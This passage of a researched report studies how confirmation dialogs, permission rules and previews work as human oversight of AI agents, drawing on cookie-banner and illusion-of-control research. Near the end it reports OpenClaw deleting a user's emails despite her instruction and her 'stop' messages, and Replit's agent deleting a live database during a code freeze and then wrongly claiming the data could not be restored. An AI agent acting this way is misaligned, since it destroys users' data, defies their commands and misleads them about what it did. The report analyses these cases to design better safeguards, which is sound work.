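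The increase in interruptions is small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase may disappear when measured per action. Anthropic's later report found that a prompt led to about five actions for novices at the task and about 12 for experts. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 130. This comparison is rough because one report measures experience by sessions and the other by apparent knowledge of the task. At Anthropic itself, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

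The figures also don't show that individual users changed their habits. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

Why people interrupt an agent matters more for safety than how often they do it. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons involved a dangerous action. People interrupt mainly to get better work, as they do when they reject plans.

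Interrupting also has a disadvantage, even for skilled users, because it comes after the agent has started to act. It works well when a long task is drifting off course, but a command that deletes a folder or sends an email may finish before anyone can react. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds. Many practitioners also aren't watching while the agent works. In the survey, 52% said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40% said they let it run with little monitoring.

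In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising automation makes people worse at supervising it. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice at handling failures as the machine does more by itself. They expect the same with agents, because users who rarely need to step in lose their skills and their sense of what the agent is doing. Their position paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI, so it doesn't measure how fast this happens to people who supervise agents. Anthropic's data can't settle the question either, because it covers how often people interrupt but not how many harmful actions they miss.

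## What do cookie banners show about consent that changes little?

A user who reads a dialog carefully and refuses gains nothing if the refusal has no effect. The best evidence of this comes from cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept or reject tracking. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person across many sites. Anyone can visit a website and record what it sends to advertisers, so researchers have measured both how people answer banners and what the answers change.

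### What European law asked for

In 2009 the European Union changed its ePrivacy Directive to require consent before a website stores anything on a visitor's device that the service doesn't strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information and by a clear action, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In October 2019 the EU's highest court confirmed that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

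A website that doesn't track anyone can follow EU privacy rules without a banner, but many sites kept tracking and added one. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of popular European websites showed a cookie notice after the GDPR took effect, up from 46% in January 2018, while the number of outside services on European sites barely changed. In the study's sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018, about 86% offered either no choice or only a button to confirm.

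Banners probably became the visible form of compliance because they are easy to check. A regulator can see at a glance whether a site has one, but needs special software to find out what the site sends to advertisers. Website owners can also buy ready-made banners from companies called consent management platforms. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined archived copies of 11,364 European websites and found that the share using such a platform rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024.

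### How design changes the answer

Utz and colleagues tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The notices worked as described, so refusing did block cookies. Visitors responded far more often when the notice was in the bottom left corner (37%) than when it was a thin bar at the top (3%). The corner notice covered more of the text, and some people later said they had clicked because it stopped them from reading.

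Defaults mattered even more. One notice listed several categories of cookies, each with a box. Of those who answered, 84% accepted everything when the boxes started out ticked, compared with 0.16%, or two people out of 1,239, when they started out empty. Cookiebot, a consent management platform, had data on about three million answers from other websites, where the acceptance rates were 99% with ticked boxes and 6% with empty ones. Most people submitted whatever the notice had already selected, so the website's owner largely decided whether their click meant yes or no.

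A short survey suggests that many visitors misunderstood the choice. Of 94 people who said what they expected to happen if they declined, 28 thought they would lose access to the site and 12 thought the site would behave as if they had accepted. Very few visitors took the survey, so these proportions are rough.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested how hiding the button for refusing affects consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the page and by 23 when it didn't. People could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of interactions never went beyond the first. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, so the effect could differ among other people.

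The same researchers examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five main platforms. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. A careful visitor would also have had trouble making an informed choice, because the typical site that listed its partner companies named 315 of them, and reading their descriptions would have taken about half an hour.

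### What the click changes

These experiments show how easily a website can get visitors to accept tracking, but they don't measure how much tracking a refusal prevents. A redesign that persuaded every visitor to refuse would protect nobody if websites ignored the refusals. A stronger test is to visit the same websites and compare their tracking before a click, after a refusal and after an acceptance.

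Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, ran this test on banners that follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, an advertising industry standard. These banners turn the visitor's answer into a short code, called a consent string, which advertisers on the page can read. The researchers compared this code with what the visitor had done. Of 1,426 websites, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Of 508 sites that allowed people to refuse, 27 recorded full consent after a refusal.

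They also counted how often the browser contacted known tracking companies. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, made a similar count from Britain in May 2026. They reached 2,061 websites, of which 1,058 had a cookie notice, and managed to refuse on 602. The table gives the average number of tracking requests per site:

| Study | Before a choice | After refusal | After acceptance |
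|---|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues | 22.5 | 28.8 | 39.6 |
| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | 43.4 | 44.5 | 218.5 |

One can express the effect of the click as the share of tracking that a visitor avoids by refusing instead of accepting:

share avoided = 1 − (requests after refusal / requests after acceptance)

This gives 27% for the 2019 data and 80% for the 2026 data. The studies covered different websites and counted trackers differently, so the difference isn't proof that banners have improved. The 80% may also be too high for a typical site, because the crawler could refuse only where it found a working button, and those sites may honor refusals more often. Even so, it is too high for anyone to claim that refusing never matters.

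However, refusing doesn't undo the tracking that happened before the choice. In both studies, sites contacted trackers before the visitor had clicked anything, and refusing did not reduce the number of trackers. In the 2019 data, the number rose. Matte and colleagues suspect that some tracking scripts load only after the visitor answers, whatever the answer is. Clarke and Mehrnezhad report that 62% of sites made more tracking requests after a refusal than before it, but the average hardly changed, and many sites would show an increase by chance because requests vary from one visit to the next. Some of the remaining tracking may also be legal, since Britain exempted certain analytics and security cookies from consent in February 2026. An earlier study of 97,000 European websites, which Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite, found that 65% of sites with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising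 cookies after a refusal.

The effect of the click also determines how much a better banner is worth. Suppose that restoring the "reject all" button to the first page lowers acceptance by 23 percentage points, as in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues. The average visit then causes fewer tracking requests:

requests avoided per visit = 0.23 × (requests after acceptance − requests after refusal)

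The button prevents 40 requests per visit with the 2026 figures and 2.5 with the 2019 figures, so the same improvement in people's choices prevents 16 times as many requests in the first case.

Refusing changed much less in California, where the law lets websites sell and share personal data until a person opts out. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 websites from California in late 2025, first without opting out and then after opting out in several ways, including through the sites' own consent tools and a browser setting called Global Privacy Control. With every method, the sites loaded only slightly less advertising material.

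Consent changes little partly because a person's choice often never reaches advertisers. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertisers in their data never received a consent string. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls it a design flaw that websites contact advertisers as usual, attach a note that the person has opted out, and rely on the advertisers to discard the data. According to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), cookies that a person accepts on one site are also sent to trackers when the person later visits other sites, before they have answered those sites' banners.

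A request to an advertiser doesn't prove misuse, because the advertiser might discard the data. But an earlier study that Aziz and Wilson discuss compared advertisers' bids to show adverts to Californians who had and hadn't opted out. In most cases the bids were statistically indistinguishable, which is hard to explain if opting out deprives advertisers of useful data.

### Enforcement and reform

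Regulators have had some success in changing the banners themselves. Dimova and colleagues followed 2,479 websites that had a banner throughout 2018–2024, and the share that offered both accept and reject options rose from 3% to 31%. Countries whose regulators had published guidance on banners tended to do better (a correlation of 0.62), as did those with more enforcement cases (0.42). In France, reject buttons became much more common after the regulator penalised Google and Meta in December 2021 for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Correlations between countries can't show that enforcement caused the change, and one of the study's authors works for the French regulator, but the timing in France supports that explanation.

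A reject button is easy to require because anyone can see whether it is there. The archived pages are evidence of better choices, but they can't show whether pressing the button reduced tracking.

The European Commission has proposed reducing the number of consent questions people are asked. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws to cut companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One provision, Article 88b, would have let people state their preference once in the browser and required websites to respect it. Dimova and colleagues favour Article 88b because a single signal would be easier for people to use and for regulators to check.

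The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped Article 88b in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners") that this followed intensive lobbying. In September, 19 organisations asked the EU to restore Article 88b, according to Rijo (2026) in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*.

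The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and some cookies, such as those that limit how often a person sees an advert, would no longer need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The position puts no obligation on browsers. None of it is law yet, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The waiting period would spare people some banners, but it wouldn't make websites track less after a refusal.

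California already gives a browser signal legal force. With Global Privacy Control, a person's browser sends every website they visit a request not to sell or share their data, and companies covered by the state's privacy law must obey. Every major browser adopted an older signal, Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, but no law required websites to respect it, and it failed. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, a 2022 settlement between California and the retailer Sephora established that ignoring Global Privacy Control breaks the law. From 2027 every browser must offer Californians the setting. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that three states have taken enforcement action and that compliance is slowly improving.

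With Global Privacy Control, a person answers once instead of being asked repeatedly. But the results from California show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee an effect. Aziz and Wilson cite several earlier studies in which about half of publishers failed to record the opt-out correctly when the signal was on. A single preference helps only if it reaches the companies that hold the data and they act on it.

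### How far the comparison with agents holds

Like cookie banners, confirmation dialogs for agents interrupt people who are trying to do something else and repeat a question that is hard to evaluate. Few visitors know what 315 companies will do with their data, just as few users can tell what a script will do from one line of command text. People click both away out of the habit described earlier.

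Companies that design cookie banners have different incentives from those that design confirmation dialogs for agents. A website that sells targeted advertising usually earns more when visitors accept tracking, so it benefits from a confusing banner. An agent's maker also benefits from approvals, because the work goes faster, but it suffers when an approved action does visible damage. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will probably notice within hours, complain and perhaps stop paying. Nobody notices one more tracking request, and the harm from tracking is spread over millions of people who can't trace it to a particular click.

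This difference matters less when the damage stays hidden, as with a leaked password, because the agent's maker then faces little more pressure than a website does. Companies will therefore probably guard against deleted files more carefully than against leaked data, unless they deliberately look for leaks.

Refusing is also more inconvenient with an agent than on a website. A website usually works just as well after a visitor rejects tracking, which may be why designers who want consent hide buttons and tick boxes in advance. Refusing an agent's request delays the user's own work, so users can approve carelessly even when the dialog's two buttons are equally prominent. Banning manipulative design would therefore probably help less with agents than it has with banners.

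On the other hand, denying an agent's command is usually more effective than rejecting a cookie, because the agent's software can stop the command without anyone else's cooperation, while a website often passes the refusal on to companies that may ignore it. The weak points are otherwise similar. A site that tracks people before they choose resembles an agent that acts without asking (a low *a* in the formula for the share of harm stopped), and one that tracks them after they refuse resembles an agent that causes the same harm another way (a low *h*).

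The method of the banner studies carries over well. Researchers could plant harmful actions in an agent's tasks and have a script, instead of a person, deny each one whenever a dialog appears. The script doesn't need to understand the dialog or pay attention, so *f* and *d* both equal 1 and the formula reduces to:

largest share of harm the dialog can stop = a × h

With the illustrative values used earlier, this is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. If a product scored 20%, clearer wording and more attentive users could not raise the share above 20%. The test needs no human participants, so a company could repeat it for every new version of its agent. The company would still have to test real people to learn how much of that maximum they achieve.

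The banner experiments give another reason to distrust approval rates. If pre-ticking a box can raise acceptance from almost nothing to 84%, a high approval rate may reflect which button the dialog highlights or what happens when the user presses Enter. A company that wants to know what its users would allow has to vary the design and see whether their answers change.

Lawmakers could also repeat a mistake by requiring only that agents ask before acting. Such a rule would be easy to check and would produce many dialogs, as European law produced cookie banners. A rule about results would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to measure what agents do after people refuse.

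Replacing repeated questions with one lasting preference makes sense for agents too. Many already let users write permission rules, but how well these rules work depends on what enforces them. A written instruction not to touch customer data works only if the model follows it, just as Do Not Track works only if websites honor it. Software that blocks access to the data works even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

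## Do approvals and previews make people feel more in control than they are?

A confirmation dialog or an editable plan can change both what an agent does and how much control people feel they have over it. People can feel in control even when their choices change little. This false sense of control could make agents more dangerous if it leads people to check less or hand over riskier work. Psychologists studied such feelings long before AI agents existed, but some of their best-known findings have turned out weaker than they first appeared.

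### Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defines the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds justify. Langer predicted that people would form it in games of pure chance that shared some features with activities that take skill. Clark and Wohl (2021) list the four features Langer identified over six studies: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity. A confirmation dialog has at least the first two, because the user picks a button and takes part in the agent's work.

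In the best-known of the six studies, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces, letting some choose a ticket and handing one to the others. Before the draw, the experimenter asked what price they would sell their ticket for. According to *Deployment of Personal Luck*, people who had chosen their ticket asked for nearly 4.5 times as much as those who had been handed one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

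Another study tested involvement by giving some participants their lottery ticket bit by bit over several days and others theirs all at once. On the day of the draw, participants could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had received their ticket bit by bit, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of the others.

Later researchers have struggled to repeat these results. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried in four experiments to replicate Langer's findings and those of a related study, and failed each time. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports a much larger test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted,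 unless the choice actually made that outcome more likely.

Two buttons alone are therefore a weak reason to expect an illusion of control. Involvement may still matter, since the 17 experiments were about choice. Unlike a lottery player, an agent's user has some real control, because denying a command usually stops it. If users are mistaken, it is in overestimating how much that control achieves.

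### Control over publication

The best evidence that feeling in control can lead people to take more risk comes from privacy research. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) starts from the Peltzman effect, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. For example, drivers who wear seat belts tend to drive more recklessly. The researchers suspected that people who control whether their information becomes public think too little about what others will do with it afterwards.

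In Brandimarte and colleagues' first experiment, 132 students answered questions for profiles on a planned campus website. One group knew that every profile would go online, and the other knew that only a random half would. The second group faced less risk, yet they answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers attribute this to the loss of control. Lower motivation to fill in a profile that might never appear is a less likely explanation, because the gap was widest for intrusive questions and both groups wrote about as much in answer to open questions.

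The second experiment, with 200 students, varied who would see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff could read their answers. When publication was certain, staff access made less difference. Students who were sure their profiles would be published, with staff able to read them, worried less about privacy than students who were unsure about publication and whose only readers would be other students.

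The third experiment is the closest to a confirmation dialog. The researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and planned to publish the anonymous answers. All the students could keep an answer private by skipping the question. For one group, answering counted as permission to publish. The others had to tick a box to give permission, either once for all their answers or separately for each one. Students disclosed more when they had to give explicit permission, and most when every question had its own box. The researchers also asked one of the single-box groups for their gender, age and country of birth, which make a person much easier to identify. Everyone in that group agreed to let the researchers publish all three.

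The boxes that explicitly asked for permission led people to release more information. Brandimarte and colleagues argue that the boxes did this by calming people's worries about privacy, but their analysis only partly supports this. When they accounted for the students' reported worries, the effect of the boxes shrank by 12% to 25%, which leaves most of it unexplained. The boxes may also have made the researchers seem more trustworthy. The experiments also can't show that anyone revealed too much, because there is no objective standard for how much a person should disclose.

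### Settings that do nothing

A control can also please people without working. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *The Illusion of Control*, gave people social media feeds with settings whose effects were hard to judge. One slider supposedly selected posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

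The effect was much smaller in a later, larger experiment. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, had 762 people from a panel that represents American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. In the original study, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. The new estimate was 0.13 points, and the data were compatible with no effect. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, closer to the original design, also found a small effect.

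Hsu and colleagues separated people who used a slider from those who only saw it. Among those who used a fake slider, the estimated chance of a high rating for feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. About 70% of the people who had a slider didn't use it, and they felt no more in control than people who had no slider.

### A plan that people could edit but rarely did

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers of an agent that works in Excel, gives a different impression of unused controls. In the study, 24 spreadsheet users did one task with an agent that started work at once and a similar task with one that planned first. Some made a budget and a schedule, while the others used tables of data to choose a holiday and a film.

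In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps. Users could rewrite, reorder or delete steps in a panel, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps. The agent couldn't edit the workbook until the user pressed a button to start.

Fourteen of the 24 people praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan as a way to steer the agent, but only two edited it in the panel. Ten changed the first plan in any way, including through the chat, and six ran part of a plan to see how it was going.

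Participants rated the finished workbooks about the same with and without plan mode. Of the 24, 22 said they were very satisfied with the result when they used plan mode, and 23 when they didn't. Nineteen said the result was what they had been aiming for with plan mode, and 20 said so without it. Yet as a group they preferred plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, including how well they could steer the tool towards their goals.

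Plan mode did change how people worked. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and so explained more of what they wanted before it edited the workbook. They stated only 14% of their requirements after seeing the agent's edits, compared with 41% without a plan. They also spent fewer turns on corrections (1.4 against 2.2), and the agent generated about a third less text. The task took longer, 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8. Most of these changes came from the questions. On average, people stated 4.1 requirements in answer to questions and 0.7 in response to the plan.

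Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it valuable in itself, because seeing the plan may help people work with the agent even if they never edit it. They cite a similar result from a data analysis study, in which tools for steering an AI system made people feel more in control but did not improve their performance.

People can have real control even if they don't use it. Someone who reads a plan and finds nothing wrong has no reason to edit it, but might well have corrected a bad one. Claude Code users often do reject plans. To find out whether the spreadsheet users' feeling of control was justified, the researchers would have had to plant a mistaken or harmful step in some plans and count how many people removed it. They measured the quality of the workbooks but not harm, and the tasks gave the agent little opportunity to cause harm.

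The design of Kumar and colleagues' study may explain why participants valued features they didn't use, whereas an unused slider had no effect in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. The participants in Kumar's study watched a demonstration of the plan panel, then described their reactions to a researcher from the company that made it. The other agent needed no demonstration, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced people's opinions.

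### Three ways to set permissions

Standing rules let users decide in advance what an agent may do. Ting Yan compared them with two other designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the source of the overreach results in earlier sections. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

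One group answered a dialog for every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and passing the other ten to the user. The third group began by writing four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions fell under none of the rules and ran automatically.

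| | Dialog for every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Dialogs per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a dialog appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on rules and dialogs | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every dialog (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

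Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) required the agent to ask first, 16 prohibited the action and 10 allowed it. Most rules therefore left the decision to a dialog, where people in this group approved overreaching actions two thirds of the time. They approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than either of the other groups did.

The rule on private information was the clearest missed chance to block overreach. No task required private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with any task. Ten of the 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose to be asked and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If those 23 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 53% of the overreach instead of 40%. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, and keeping the option open may have seemed sensible.

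It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Rarer threats can't explain it, because overreach made up about 52% of their dialogs, compared with only 39% in the group that saw every action. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, much as the students with boxes to tick felt safer about publication. But Yan didn't ask for their reasons. The approval rates are also hard to compare, because actions under a "never" rule didn't reach a dialog, which removed some of the most cautious decisions. The overall blocking rates don't have this problem, since they count every overreaching action.

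Afterwards, participants rated how much they had felt in control. Ratings were high in all three groups and didn't differ reliably. Yan concludes from this that feeling in control doesn't mean a system offers stronger protection. However, each group had only 34 to 44 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

The participants may have been right to feel in control, since they had approved most of the overreach and may have welcomed some of it. For example, all 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm their flight approved it. But that control does little to protect someone who approves a string of unnecessary purchases.

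Automated review also left the final decision to users. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to them, and they approved these actions 46% of the time. Blocking every action the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

The design's main weakness is that Yan stopped assigning people to groups at random partway through and recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the first 100 submissions, only 16 usable participants had written rules. They blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that answered every dialog, so the later recruits don't explain the result. But with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. The simulation also had no real consequences and took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would improve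 their rules with experience.

### Confidence when people miss errors

Confidence that one has checked an agent's work can be just as misleading as a sense of control, though the two are different. In their study of programmers, discussed earlier, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault.

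Each participant had two tasks with a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required automatic checks. But they examined a risk relevant to the task's requirements in only 40, produced evidence of the fault in 35, and recognised it in 30. Anyone who counted only whether people had checked would have concluded that oversight was working well.

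People had some idea of how hard they had looked. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the task where they succeeded. But they couldn't judge whether they had done enough. Halfway through, the researchers showed everyone how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but average confidence on the tasks with hidden faults barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

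An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a few uneventful approvals may undo the effect of a recent failure.

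In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help people find errors by improving the agent's display. They ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using the web agent Magentic-UI. Its normal display lists every step the agent takes. One task in the first study was to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it often made one up. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed.

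The second study compared shorter summaries. People recognized 39% of the agent's wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks were different for each summary, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

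In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the normal display with one that combined the list and links to the evidence. People who spotted an error did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

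Participants made 48 judgements with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The small gain in accuracy therefore came from accepting more correct answers. The new display didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

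One reason may be that the list showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. A plan or summary in a confirmation dialog can mislead in the same way if it relies on the agent's account. However, there were so few participants that the true increase in confidence could be anywhere from almost zero to very large. Both of these oversight studies also concern finished work, whereas a confirmation dialog appears before the agent acts.

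### Does feeling in control lead to riskier delegation?

The two oversight studies give the most direct evidence of a gap between how much control people feel and how much they have, because they compare people's confidence in a judgement with whether it was right. The evidence from Yan and from Kumar and colleagues is less direct, because nobody asked their participants how much they thought their control had achieved. Those participants felt in control while overreach went ahead or the results stayed the same.

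None of these studies shows that the feeling of control itself makes people delegate riskier work. To show that, researchers would have to raise people's sense of control without changing their actual control, and see whether they delegate riskier work. Kumar's participants were assigned tasks and couldn't choose what to delegate. In Yan's experiment, all three groups felt similarly in control, so that feeling can't easily explain why one group approved more overreach.

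The last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is slight evidence against the idea, since participants became more confident without accepting more wrong answers. But 12 participants are too few to rule out a substantial effect. They also had to judge every answer, whereas a confident user in everyday work might not check at all.

The third privacy experiment comes closest to the necessary test. Every student could withhold their answers, and making that control explicit led them to disclose more. But letting an anonymous answer be published is a much smaller step than giving an agent access to a bank account, and people may be more careful when more is at stake.

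Researchers could run a similar experiment with agents. Two groups would use the same simulated agent with the same dialogs, but one group would also see a plan panel that they could edit, with no effect on what the agent did. The researchers could then compare which accounts people connect, how often they click "always allow" and how many planted dangerous actions they approve.

Even a modest effect could cancel out the benefit of a weak dialog. Suppose that a dialog stops a share s of the harm an agent would otherwise do, but that its presence leads people to delegate k times as much risky work. Then:

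harm with the dialog / harm without it = k × (1 − s)

The dialog increases total harm if k is greater than 1 / (1 − s). In the earlier example with the denial rate of Anthropic's testers, the dialog stopped about 9% of the harm, so a 10% increase in risky work would cancel its benefit. With the 60% denial rate from Yan's experiment, it stopped about 41%, so risky work would have to increase by about 70% to do the same. This counts only the harm, and people would also gain something from the extra work the agent did.

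## How can a dialog fail when the user is paying attention?

A user who reads every dialog and refuses every action that looks harmful can still be harmed. Such a user raises the denial rate to 1 in the formula for the share of harm stopped, but the dialog also has to appear, show what the action will do, and prevent the action when the user refuses it.

### When no dialog appears

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and, as Krebs on Security (2026) explains, acts on its own initiative. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. In the screenshots, she writes "Do not do that"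 at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent keeps issuing commands to clear the inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction when this happened. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

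*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming files, found 28 in which an instruction was lost during compaction and 38 in which the model ignored an instruction. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction had removed.

The agent apologised and promised Yue that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise can also disappear in the next compaction. The agent edited a memory file as well, and Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents survive compaction. An instruction saved there stays available, but the model can still fail to follow it.

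In the other well-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. In screenshots that Lemkin shared, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (quoted in SFist, 2025). This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of why it acted. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it.

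Yue and Lemkin had both instructed the model to get their approval before making changes. Such an instruction works only if it is still in the model's context when the action comes up, and the model applies it to that action and stops. An enforced gate puts the rule in the software that carries out the tool calls, so the dialog appears even if the instruction has dropped out of the context. Yue's "stop" messages had the same weakness as her first instruction, because they were also text that the agent might not act on.

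OpenClaw has a gate for commands, but its documentation page *Exec approvals* shows that in May 2026 the gate was off unless the user turned it on. The June version adds that the machine running the command enforces the approvals. If the gate needs an answer and the app that would show the dialog isn't available, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. Both versions date from after Yue's accident, so they don't establish which settings she had. But they show how a product can include a working gate while a user who types "confirm before acting" only gives the agent an instruction.

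Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent only plans. Of these changes, separating the databases is the most dependable way to prevent a repeat, because an agent with no connection to the live data can't delete it.

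A user can turn off a safeguard for one task and then be unprotected during later ones. In one of the 290 reports, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The user had a good reason to allow those deletions, but the protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### When the dialog doesn't show the effect

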